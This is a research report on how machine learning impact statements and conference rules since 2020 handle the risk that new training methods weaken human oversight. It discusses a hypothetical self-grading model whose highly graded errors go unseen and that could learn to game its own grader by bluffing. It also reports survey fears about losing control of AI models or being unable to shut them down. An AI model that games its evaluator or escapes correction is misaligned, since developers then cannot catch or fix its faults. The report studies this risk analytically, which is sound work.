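# How well machine learning impact statements anticipate the safety risks of new capability methods

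## What is an impact statement, and what counts as foreseeing a safety risk?

An impact statement is a passage in a research paper that discusses the good and bad effects the work may have on society. In 2020 the practice spread through machine learning, the field that builds computer systems that learn from data. That year the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the world's largest AI conferences, began requiring a statement with every submission. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) puts anticipation first among the possible benefits. Researchers know their own methods in depth, so they can point to risks that others would miss, perhaps early enough for someone to act.

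How well that works depends on the kind of harm. With some new training methods, the same change that makes AI systems better at their tasks may also make them harder for people to check or correct. This harm can occur even if nobody misuses the method and nothing malfunctions. To judge whether authors foresee it, we first need to decide what they would have had to write and when in the paper's life they could have written it.

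### From preprint to decision

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Many start by posting a preprint, a version of the paper that goes online before anyone has reviewed it. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and the NeurIPS handbook (2026) both allow this. The authors then submit an anonymous copy to the conference. A few researchers from the same field review it, the authors reply, and an area chair (a senior researcher who handles a batch of papers) recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the full-paper deadline for 6 May and the decision date for 24 September, about twenty weeks later.

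The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.52%, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). But if a rejected paper has a preprint, the preprint stays online, and anyone can use the method.

When authors submit a paper, they address its possible harms in an impact statement, a checklist, or both. The rules vary by conference and have changed since 2020. The checklist consists of questions answered yes, no or not applicable, including one about societal impact. NeurIPS asks authors to justify each answer in one or two sentences, and publishes the final checklist with the paper.

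A reviewer with ethical concerns about a paper can raise an ethics flag by ticking a box on the review form, which sends the paper to separate ethics reviewers. According to the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers, ethics reviewers comment on risks and suggest mitigations, but only the main program committee accepts or rejects papers.

Researchers write an impact statement after they have finished the work. Prunkl and colleagues contrast this with two older kinds of review, by the institutional boards that approve experiments on people and by research funders, which both look at a project near its beginning. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the ethics flag. By the time a reviewer can raise one, the researchers have usually chosen the problem, built the system and run most of the experiments. If they have posted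 a preprint, the public may also have had the method for months.

Writing the impact statement late has one advantage for foresight, which is that the authors already have their results. They know what the method does, though they may not know how people will use it.

### What the authors would have to foresee

A capability method is a technique whose main purpose is to make AI systems better at tasks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe general capabilities as including accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make a series of decisions. They stress that improving these capabilities can help or harm safety, because a more intelligent model avoids some failures more easily but can also do damage more easily. Calling a technique a capability method therefore doesn't imply that it is harmful. The definition goes by main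 purpose because some techniques are hard to classify. For example, some researchers see training a model on people's preferences as safety work, but Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that it also makes models more capable, because users prefer smarter models.

External supervision means anything outside the model that guides or checks its training, such as human ratings, human-written tasks, or reasoning that people can read. It often supports oversight, which is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, judge it and correct it.

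"Oversight" usually has a narrower meaning, referring to staff who watch a system while it runs, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and counts as an overseer a developer who studies a system's behaviour over many tasks and then retrains it. The wider sense fits better here, because developers apply a training method before a system goes into use.

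*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight that help show where a training method can do harm. An overseer needs causal power (some means of changing what the system does), epistemic access (enough understanding to know when to act), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two depend on the person and the job, while a training method mostly affects the first two. For instance, it can reduce epistemic access by producing a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, or reduce causal power by removing the human ratings that developers adjusted to change the model's behaviour.

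A method can remove external supervision without weakening oversight, though. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself needs no human games or ratings, but anyone can still look at the board and see who won. Oversight weakens only when a check disappears and people have no other good way to find out how the system is doing. An oversight-relevant risk is the risk that a method weakens oversight in this way, whether or not anyone misuses the method.

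This risk does not fit neatly into the usual lists of AI harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible, which can be people who intend harm (misuse), AI systems that pursue unintended goals (misalignment), or the interaction of many systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds a category for mistakes. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a category for malfunctions, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters.

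A method can weaken oversight without anyone misusing it, any group being treated worse, or anything failing in deployment. It can raise test scores and cut costs exactly as its authors hoped, and still cause harm by hiding things that people could previously see. The NeurIPS checklist allows for this case by telling authors to consider harms that could arise when the technology is "being used as intended and functioning ...".

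A formula in Hendrycks and Mazeika shows why the harm matters even though it has no obvious victim:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The signs in the formula show that the terms interact, and the formula is not meant for calculation. Weaker oversight shrinks the last term, because a fault that someone would have caught within a week may go on for months, whatever the fault is and whoever caused it. A method can therefore make existing dangers worse without adding a new one.

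### Four grades of foresight

Suppose a team trains a language model to answer questions. Until now, the team has paid people to rate the model's answers, and training has made highly rated kinds of answer more common. In the new method, the model replaces the raters. It writes several answers to each question and grades them, and training makes the kinds of answer with the highest grades more common.

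Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the model gives low grades to 12 of those. Training makes errors like those 12 rarer, but it makes errors like the other 8 more common because they received high grades. The model may well improve on balance, and an ordinary test will show it. But a human rater would have read those 8 answers and might have noticed what they had in common, and now nobody reads them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives the general principle that assessing a system well takes judgment at least partly independent of it, whereas here the same network both answers and grades.

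The team now has to write its impact statement. It could do so at four levels of foresight.

| Grade | What the statement does | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent | Names no harm | "We see no societal consequences of this work that need discussion." |
| 2. Generic harm | Names a harm that would fit almost any paper in the field | "Like other advances in language models, our method could help people who spread disinformation." |
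| 3. Mechanism | Explains how oversight weakens | "Because the model grades its own answers, nobody reads them during training, and errors it cannot detect may spread unnoticed." |
| 4. Mechanism and response | Explains how oversight weakens and reports something done about it | "To look for such errors, two people graded 500 answers from each stage of training, and we report where they disagreed with the model." |

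A statement reaches the fourth grade only if the authors responded to the risk themselves, whether by running a test, as here, limiting release, or changing the design. Recommending further study leaves it at the third grade. This is stricter than NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), under which authors who identified a risk were to discuss how to mitigate it.

At the third grade, an impact statement doesn't have to trace a chain of events from the method to a disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding a direct link between research and a failure, because much of the danger in complex systems comes from indirect and diffuse causes. The statement only has to identify which check disappears and what people can no longer see without it.

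*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers the question on societal impact with "N/A", on the grounds that the method is itself a tool for understanding neural networks. This identifies no harms, which may be perfectly reasonable, since such a tool could, if anything, help oversight.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) has a "yes" and lists two harms. The first, that more capable reasoning models could be open to misuse "as with other capability gains", is generic almost by its own description. The second is that people might cite the paper's mathematical bounds as proof that a system is reliable and skip testing it on the task at hand. This comes close to the third grade because it identifies a check and explains how it could lapse, although the paper studies a controlled formal task and removes no check itself. When a statement contains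 harms of different grades, it seems fairest to count the highest.

These grades are a working scale for comparing statements, not an established measure. No conference uses them, and other researchers have analyzed the statements differently. For example, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, by Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, reports a qualitative thematic analysis of a sample from 2020. The scale ranks statements but doesn't measure how far apart the grades are, so an average grade would mean little. It also doesn't assess whether the response was adequate; 500 answers may be far too few. And it applies only where a method does affect oversight, which somebody has to establish separately.

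### The trouble with hindsight

An impact statement is partly a prediction, and nobody can tell on the day of publication whether its warnings are well founded. The team that warned about undetected errors might be right, or the errors might turn out to be trivial. Only later evidence can settle the question, and that evidence can be misleading. If researchers warn of a problem and then fix it, the harm never occurs and the warning looks unnecessary. If the method has weakened oversight, people are less able to notice problems, so an absence of reported problems may only mean that nobody could detect them.

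Later evidence can also make a judge unfair. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Suppose models that grade their own answers turn out, two years later, to bluff. Authors who didn't mention this risk will look careless to a judge who sees only the worry that came true, but when they wrote, bluffing was one of dozens of worries, most of which came to nothing. Studying only the methods that went wrong makes this bias worse, because it turns up many authors who failed to warn and leaves out those who gave no warning about a similar method that turned out fine.

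Writers on research ethics have tried to limit researchers' responsibility to what was foreseeable. Nishi and colleagues cite earlier work by Do and colleagues that separates unintended consequences from unanticipated ones and holds researchers responsible for those they could have foreseen. ICML's *Research Ethics* similarly accepts that authors need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". This standard is difficult to apply because hindsight distorts judgments of what was foreseeable.

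A fairer test uses only what existed when the paper came out. A risk counts as foreseeable if someone had already published the worry, if the authors' own experiments showed signs of it, or if a competent reader could have worked it out from the description of the method. The risk from the model that grades itself meets the last condition, because a reader can easily infer that nobody else grades its answers. But suppose the model later learns a specific trick, such as ending every wrong answer with a confident summary that earns a high grade. Hardly anyone could have predicted that from the paper, so it would be wrong to mark the authors down for missing it.

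## What have the conferences required since 2020, and what did they drop?

A fair judgment of what authors foresaw has to account for what the conferences asked them, because authors who are asked about misuse will mostly write about misuse. The conferences have changed their questions several times since 2020, and the idea behind the questions dates from 2018.

### The 2018 proposal

In 2018, members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed using peer review to make researchers address the harm their work might do. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues set out the plan in the blog post *It's Time to Do Something*, which they reissued as a paper in 2021. They complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if doctors described what a treatment cures but never its side effects. They wanted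 peer reviewers to insist that researchers consider all reasonable impacts, good and bad, in papers and grant proposals. Papers already covered the good impacts at length, so in practice this meant adding the bad ones. Reviewers could start immediately, without waiting for conferences to change their rules.

"Reasonable" is hard to define. Hecht and colleagues suggested press coverage as a possible first threshold, so that authors should address a relevant harm if the media had reported widely on it. This is easy to apply and fair to authors, but it suits new training methods badly. Journalists can write about faked videos once people have made some, but they are unlikely to have covered a harm that depends on a technique published last week. The worked examples also lean toward harms from applications, such as low pay for people who do small online tasks, the energy that blockchains use,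 and the jobs lost when a device for disabled people replaces a paid helper. An outsider could see these harms without knowing how the technology works.

Hecht and colleagues argued that researchers already make uncertain predictions whenever they promise benefits. This was their reply to the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They also thought many harms were easy to foresee, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on jobs.

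They proposed only modest enforcement. They argued that conferences should publish even papers that seemed likely to do more harm than good, but that universities and colleagues should consider a researcher's habit of choosing harmful projects as a mark against them in hiring and promotion. They discouraged boilerplate and expected some authors to write it anyway, but thought even boilerplate would improve on papers that almost never considered negative impacts.

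### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

NeurIPS took up the idea two years later. In its 2020 *Call For Papers*, it required every submission to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to cover both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit. In an FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) recommended Hecht and colleagues' paper as guidance.

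The FAQ also let authors write that a discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". NeurIPS supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

The NeurIPS exemption for general work matters most for capability methods. A new training method usually has no particular application, because people can use it for almost anything. For oversight-relevant risks, that generality is closer to a reason for concern than a reason for exemption, since a weakness in a common training method can affect every system trained with it.

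The organisers gave answers that are hard to reconcile about whether a paper could be rejected because of its statement. In the FAQ, they wrote that no submission would be rejected solely because of the section, although reviewers would check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately. In the call for papers, they reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for example if its methods reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to injure. An organiser quoted in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) said that a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics.

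The answers are consistent if we take them to mean that the chairs could reject harmful research but wouldn't reject good research for having a thin statement. In practice, a poor statement could still delay a paper that somebody had already flagged. Prunkl and colleagues report that the chairs accepted some flagged papers only on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic data. A one-line statement seems to have carried little risk for a paper that nobody flagged.

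### From a section to a question

The rule lasted one year. In March 2021 the next program chairs replaced the compulsory section with a checklist question (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). They had read a survey of the 2020 authors, listened to that year's conference workshop on broader impacts, and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it.

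The chairs also wanted to cover more topics with little extra work for authors, so the checklist included reproducibility, limitations and research ethics as well as societal impact. They built it into the paper template, hoping that authors would see the questions early enough to act on them. They called the 2020 statement requirement and the new ethics review "a huge step forward for the community", and did not argue that the statements had failed to identify harms.

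*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) quotes the new question: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The chairs preferred a yes, but accepted a no and told reviewers to reward candour about harms. In 2020, authors outside the exemption had to write something about the effects of their work, but from 2021 they could comply by answering no.

The page limit also began to cover discussion of harm, which had been exempt in 2020. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts when using the extra space. One page was ample, since the 2020 statements averaged 169 words by Ashurst and colleagues' count. But authors short of space could fill it with another experiment instead, and they had a reason to, since reviewers judge papers mostly on technical merit.

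The chairs' position has some merit, because a discussion inside the paper may stay closer to the method than a paragraph added before the references, and that closeness matters for oversight-relevant risks. But NeurIPS now lets authors put the discussion in the supplemental material where appropriate and doesn't require reviewers to read that material, so authors have less incentive to write it carefully.

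NeurIPS no longer requires a separate impact statement or gives authors extra space for one, but it has kept ethics review and the question about negative impacts. It also now has a Code of Ethics that authors must follow. Ashurst and colleagues write that NeurIPS removed the requirement, while the NeurIPS (2021) ethics guidelines say the checklist "consolidated the effort started in 2020". Both descriptions are partly true. In 2025 NeurIPS told authors that they "should still consider any potential negative societal impacts", although they didn't need a section with that title.

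Some rules have since become stricter. In 2021, authors could choose whether to justify their checklist answers and whether to publish the checklist with an accepted paper. NeurIPS now requires both and rejects without review any paper that lacks the checklist. The impact question, which covered only harms in 2021, again requires authors to consider both benefits and harms.

### The rules in 2026

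In the NeurIPS template for 2026, societal impact is question 10 of 16. The guidance says that much research is foundational and asks for a negative application only where there is a direct path to it. For example, a paper on a better image generator might point out that people could use it for disinformation, but a paper on "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" needn't point out that it could help someone train such a generator faster.

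Read strictly, this exemption applies only to remote applications, not to the method's own effects. A training method that removes human raters, for example, removes them from every training run, whatever anyone later does with the model. The same guidance also covers harm from technology that works correctly, which would include this case. But an author who has just invented a generic algorithm may well stop reading at the explicit exemption for generic algorithms.

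Leaving out a discussion of impacts can nonetheless hurt a paper's chances more than the 2020 FAQ suggested. One example of a clear ethics concern in the NeurIPS handbook for reviewers is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, meaning the serious harm that well-intentioned work could also make possible. Reviewers may ask for a revision or recommend rejection. Yet under the same handbook, a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers use their own discretion in deciding how to treat an honest "no" for a paper on a dual-use method.

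ICML still requires an impact statement, a kind of rule that NeurIPS dropped. The statement goes in a separate section outside the page limit, and ICML refers authors to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 for tips. The requirement dates back to at least 2024, when ICML's rules told authors to address their use of copyrighted data in the statement.

However, authors can meet the requirement without identifying any impact. ICML's call for its 2026 conference, last revised in December 2025, still lets them use a ready-made statement verbatim. In it, authors say that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". On the scale from silence to mechanism and response, this counts as silence because it names no specific consequence.

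ICML offers the text for papers whose implications are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". More capable models are the most familiar consequence of machine learning research, so researchers who propose a capability method could easily conclude that they meet this test. ICML encourages them to think about whether their work needs more, and warns that the statement will be visible if somebody flags the paper. In another 2026 change, ICML now publishes the original submission of each accepted paper beside the final version, together with the reviews, so outsiders can check whether the authors changed their statement.

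The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lets authors decide whether to include an ethics statement. For 2026, it encouraged a statement of up to one page, outside the page limit, from those who felt that their paper raised questions under its code of ethics. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", which could cover a training method. But authors who see no problem write nothing, so readers can't tell whether they dismissed the risk or never considered it. ICLR has kept the statement optional for 2027. It does require authors that year to disclose how they used AI in preparing the paper, so it doesn't object to compulsory sections in general.

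The language processing conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced the service's checklist for responsible research, which was based largely on that year's NeurIPS checklist. Reviewers used the answers, and a misleading one could get a paper rejected without review, but readers of the published paper didn't see the answers.

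*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the completed checklist would be published with every accepted paper, starting with the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) and continuing at later ACL conferences. The change was intended to encourage authors to think harder about their answers, since everyone could read them. Publication also lets other people compare an answer with what the method later turned out to do, although the usefulness of the answers still depends on the questions.

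### Where a loss of oversight would fit

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics lists eight areas of particular concern. One test of their reach is whether any of them would require the team in the earlier example to mention that its language model grades its own answers in place of human raters.

| Area in the code | What authors should consider | Where the self-grading method might come up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harm, injury or death through direct use, side effects or misuse | As a side effect, if errors that nobody read could injure someone |
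| Security | Vulnerabilities, or serious accidents in real-world use | If such an error could cause an accident |
| Discrimination | Excluding people or treating them worse, for instance in healthcare or credit | If the model gives high grades to discriminatory answers |
| Bias and fairness | Bias in models or data against particular groups | If the model gives high grades to biased answers |
| Deception and harassment | Fraud, impersonation, political manipulation, hate speech | Only if someone misuses the model |
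| Surveillance | Collecting or analysing bulk data about people | Nowhere |
| Environment | Emissions, consumption, fossil fuel extraction | Only through the energy that training uses |
| Human rights | Illegal activity, or denying people their rights | Only if someone misuses the model |

The safety provision comes closest to covering this case because it includes side effects, which can occur without anyone misusing the technology. But it asks authors to start from an injury, and the team can't identify an injury or a victim because nobody reads the wrong answers that the model grades highly. The team doesn't know whether those answers concern medicine doses or football scores.

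Two other entries are less relevant than they appear. "Deception" covers people who use AI to deceive other people, not models that mislead their own developers. Under "Bias and fairness," authors are asked to inspect their models and data for bias, which assumes that inspection still works.

The code touches on oversight under the heading of mitigation, where it asks researchers who release their work to share what outsiders need for "external scrutiny and auditing", such as code and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). This gives outsiders access to the files, but a team can publish every weight of a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The checklist guidance also suggests "mechanisms to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time" as a possible remedy for negative impacts. Its drafters therefore considered that someone might need to watch a system learn,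 but they presented monitoring as something authors could add and did not list its loss as a possible effect of a new method.

The flag form in the ICML ethics rules has no entry for safety. Its six categories are discrimination, inappropriate applications and impact, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, and research integrity. "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact" is the closest, because "impact" is a broad term, but the examples given are human rights and weapons. In a general instruction that is broader than the form, ICML expects a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated with the proposed methods". The loss of a safety check is such a risk when the method itself removes the check. The exception for speculative uses of general-purpose methods shouldn't apply, since the check is lost however people use the method.

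Neither conference's list covers whether the method removes a check that people relied on, or how they would notice and correct a fault without it. The team behind the self-grading method could answer both questions from its description of the method. It can still raise them unprompted, because neither conference treats its list as complete.

The wording of the lists matters because so few papers reach a specialist. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions. If each took five papers, the most that NeurIPS asks of its own ethics reviewers, they could read 280, or about 1.1% of the total. Ordinary reviewers decide which papers to refer. The closest box on the NeurIPS form is "Major Concern: Safety and security", and NeurIPS tells reviewers to request an ethics review only for a concern that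 would justify rejection if confirmed. Hardly anyone would want to reject a useful training method because the paper didn't test for what the human raters used to catch. A reviewer who wants that test has to ask for it in the ordinary review.

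## What did authors write in their statements?

NeurIPS 2020 required every accepted paper to include a broader impact statement in its final version, so researchers could compare how different teams answered the same question. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements and measured features that are easy to compute, such as length and word use. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 and grouped the contents by theme. Both studies cover only accepted papers. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote program chairs as saying that about 9% of all submissions had no impact section.

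### How much they wrote

The statements averaged 169 words, but their lengths varied widely. Half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest had 4,337 words. Theorists wrote 117 words on average, while people working on the social aspects of machine learning wrote 211.

Ashurst and colleagues also counted the authors who opted out, meaning they declined to discuss impacts at all. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, so they read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They labelled 185 of these as opt-outs, about 10% of all statements.

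Some of the short statements were hard to classify. A few authors implied that the requirement didn't apply to them but still mentioned real-world applications, and one team wrote that its method "brings risk" without saying what risk. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 ambiguous cases and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. These judgment calls make little difference, since the opt-out rate would range only from 7.4% if none of the 74 were counted to 11.3% if all were.

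The 60-word threshold probably matters more. An author could write 100 words on how fast and elegant a method is, mention no effect on anyone outside the field, and still count as having opted in. The 10% therefore measures only how many authors opted out. The share who named no harm, the lowest of the four grades of foresight, is almost certainly higher.

Opt-outs varied far more by subject than by region or employer. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, against 2% in applications and 1% in social aspects. Surprisingly, three quarters of theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they could opt out. The optimization figure is more worrying for oversight, because that field includes the general-purpose algorithms used to train models. But many new training methods also appear under headings such as deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system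 by rewarding it for good results), where opt-outs were less common.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare how much authors wrote about good and bad impacts. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" against 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a "crude proxy". An author can describe a serious harm, such as "Our method could help a government track protesters", without using any synonym of "negative", and may promise better cancer screening without using one of "positive". Length is no better as a measure of quality, and Ashurst and colleagues warn that it doesn't indicate anything about content. Still, the statements probably did emphasize benefits over harms, because Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they read them.

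### Which effects they discussed

Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements in random order, without a fixed list of topics. The first author pulled out passages and sorted them into groups, and all three authors met regularly to revise the groups. They stopped at 300 statements because new ones were adding little, then went back and counted how many of the 300 touched on each theme. With a sample of that size, the true figures for the most common themes across all the papers could easily be four or five percentage points higher or lower.

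| Theme | Share of statements | What authors typically wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | The method saves time, money or computing power |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Skewed data could lead to discrimination, or the method could reduce it |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | The system copes better with attacks and errors |
| Privacy | 19.3% | Personal data stays on the user's device, or surveillance becomes easier |
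| Generalizability | 15.3% | The method works in more settings or at a larger scale |
| Accuracy | 12.7% | Users can solve practical problems more accurately |
| Interpretability | 10.3% | People can understand the model better, or can't follow what it does |
| Environment | 10% | Training uses less energy, or a lot of it |
| Labor | 6.3% | Automation replaces workers or makes them more productive |
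| Media | 6% | People could make fake images, video or news |
| Democratization | 5.7% | More people can use the technology |

Many of the mentions counted in these figures are favourable. The 19.3% includes both authors who promised better privacy and authors who warned about surveillance. Efficiency, robustness, generalizability and accuracy are mostly technical merits, which the authors had presumably already advertised in the rest of the paper. Some authors connected these merits to society, for example by pointing out that more efficient training uses less energy, while others described only the technical merits.

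A loss of oversight could most easily be mistaken for a benefit under the top theme, efficiency. The team whose model grades its own answers could truthfully report a gain in efficiency, and even add, under the theme of labor, that the human raters may lose their jobs, without mentioning that humans would no longer be checking the answers.

### Phrases that recur

Many statements follow a few patterns. Some authors described only benefits, and some said outright that their work had no negative effects. Others copied the sentence that NeurIPS had supplied for theoretical papers. In 9% of the sample, authors argued that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, authors also called their work theoretical but went on to discuss indirect or potential effects.

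Other statements end with a caveat. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, described the benefits of their work and then noted that any reinforcement learning method could have military uses and that theirs was "no exception". This caveat applies equally to every other reinforcement learning paper from that year, so it belongs in the second grade of foresight, generic harm, as do many of the warnings that a malicious actor might misuse the technology.

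The most consequential pattern in statements about capability methods is the claim that a paper only improves on what already exists. Biggs and colleagues, who fit 3D models of human bodies to images, wrote that their method did not add "a radical new capability" to machine learning. They concluded that it was unlikely to help anyone misuse existing technology.

That is a reasonable argument about misuse, because someone who wants to do harm with existing software gains little from a slightly better version. But nearly every capability method improves on an earlier one, so nearly every author could say the same. Twenty successive gains of 5% would also multiply performance by about 2.7, even though each of the twenty teams could correctly say that it had introduced nothing radical.

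The argument works even less well for oversight. Suppose the model that grades its own answers now gets 84 of 100 questions right, where the old version got 80. This improves an existing capability and lets people do little that they couldn't do before, but people no longer read the answers during training. A small change in what a model can do may come with a large change in how well people can check it, which an author who considers only capabilities will miss.

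### What "safety" meant

Ashurst and colleagues counted 202 uses of the word "safety" in the 2020 statements, so at most about 11% of the statements contain it. They counted 403 uses of "privacy" and 884 of "bias", "biases" and "fairness" combined.

The examples in Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that when authors mentioned safety, they were often thinking of a system that might fail and hurt someone. They brought it up when explaining why robustness matters in self-driving cars, or why people need interpretable algorithms where a mistake could be dangerous. These concerns are mostly about whether a finished product works reliably, and they don't cover a training method that makes faults harder to find.

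Nanayakkara and colleagues also place 62 of the 300 statements (20.7%) in a category for recommendations on "safe and effective use of AI". Authors advised practitioners to check whether a method's assumptions held in their case, asked for more work on robustness, and suggested that a person should check a system's outputs, for example in personalised medicine. Authors who suggest this are describing oversight in the ordinary sense, but they expect a later user to add it. An author can sincerely recommend such oversight while proposing a method that makes it harder for the later user to provide.

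Neither study has a category for loss of oversight. Ashurst and colleagues listed only the most frequent words, so the absence there is weak evidence that authors rarely discussed it. The absence is stronger evidence in Nanayakkara and colleagues' study, which built its themes from what authors had written and reported types of impact that appeared in as few as 17 of 300 statements.

It still doesn't show that nobody raised the issue. If 1% of authors had raised it, a sample of 300 would contain about three cases, and a careful coder might well have put them in another category. Two of the passages that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote come fairly close to raising it. Bhatia and colleagues, in a paper on learning from people's preferences, warned that a designer who chose an inappropriate target could get "unexpected behavior in the real world". Zhou and colleagues (a different group from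 the one with the military caveat) wrote that agents trained with their method might behave in ways that people couldn't interpret.

Nanayakkara and colleagues discuss the first passage under uncertainty and the second under interpretability. The second almost reaches the third grade of foresight, because it identifies something people would be unable to see. It falls short because readers can't tell from the quoted passage whether people could see it before, and therefore whether the method took anything away.

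### The longest statement

The 4,337-word statement is from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It is the most thorough on record from that year, partly for its length and partly because the team ran experiments for it and named the people responsible for analysing threats, fairness and ethical impacts.

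Brown and colleagues wrote mostly about misuse and bias, and more briefly about energy. Under misuse they listed disinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays and abuse of legal and governmental processes. To look for evidence of misuse, they monitored online forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud. They found much discussion of misuse after the earlier model GPT-2 was released in 2019, but few experiments and no successful deployments since. They also asked professional threat analysts about well-resourced groups, such as those with state backing, and learned of no discernible change in how these groups operated.

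"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported tests of the model for gender, racial and religious bias. In the gender test, GPT-3 was given the beginnings of sentences about 388 occupations, and for 83% of them a word for a man was more likely to follow than a word for a woman. The paper also reported that training GPT-3 had taken several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for a version of GPT-2, but that the trained model could produce 100 pages of text using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

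The GPT-3 paper would probably earn the highest of the four grades if they applied to bias instead of oversight, since Brown and colleagues explained the problem of bias and ran tests to measure it. They treated oversight quite differently. In the limitations section, they acknowledged that the model's decisions are "not easily interpretable" and that it retains biases from its training data. They returned to the biases in the impact section as a matter of special concern, but left out interpretability, which they treated as a technical shortcoming that GPT-3 shared with most systems of its kind.

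The impact section discusses control of the model only in terms of misuse. Brown and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually build language models "sufficiently consistent and steerable" to interest malicious actors more. They didn't discuss there that developers can also correct a steerable model. They also wrote that a disinformation bot that produced nonsense 1% of the time would still need a person to filter its output, which would limit how far the operation could grow.

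GPT-3 learned by predicting text, as GPT-2 had, and didn't replace a group of human raters, so it would be unfair to fault its impact statement for not foreseeing the method's effect on oversight. Brown and colleagues also said openly that the impacts were numerous and that they were focusing on two. Their statement is useful mainly as an indication of which risks a well-staffed team examined when it had no page limit. The team examined how bad people might use the model and how the model might treat groups of people unfairly.

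In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), all four reviewers praised the paper's discussion of impacts. One thought it could have made a great paper by itself, and another wanted more of it in the main text. Like the paper, they mentioned bias, energy use and misuse. None asked how people would supervise or correct such a model.

### Statements since 2020

No published study appears to have counted how often impact statements mention loss of control, misalignment or weaker oversight. The closest is *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,580 ethics statements from language processing papers in the ACL's online archive. It found 480 statements from 2022, in roughly 14% of the papers retrieved for that year, and 1,100 from 2023, in roughly 23%, but it searched by section title and may have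 missed some.

More than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. Authors who did raise concerns most often mentioned bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Concerns about misinformation became more common in 2023, and Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest this may be because language models had become more widely available. Authors apparently pick up new concerns once they become visible.

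Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people about their worries. Many respondents feared "losing control and supervision" of the models, and one asked whether we might someday be unable to shut them down. The researchers discuss these fears among the concerns that laypeople raised but the ethics statements lacked. The professionals surveyed mostly raised concerns already in the statements.

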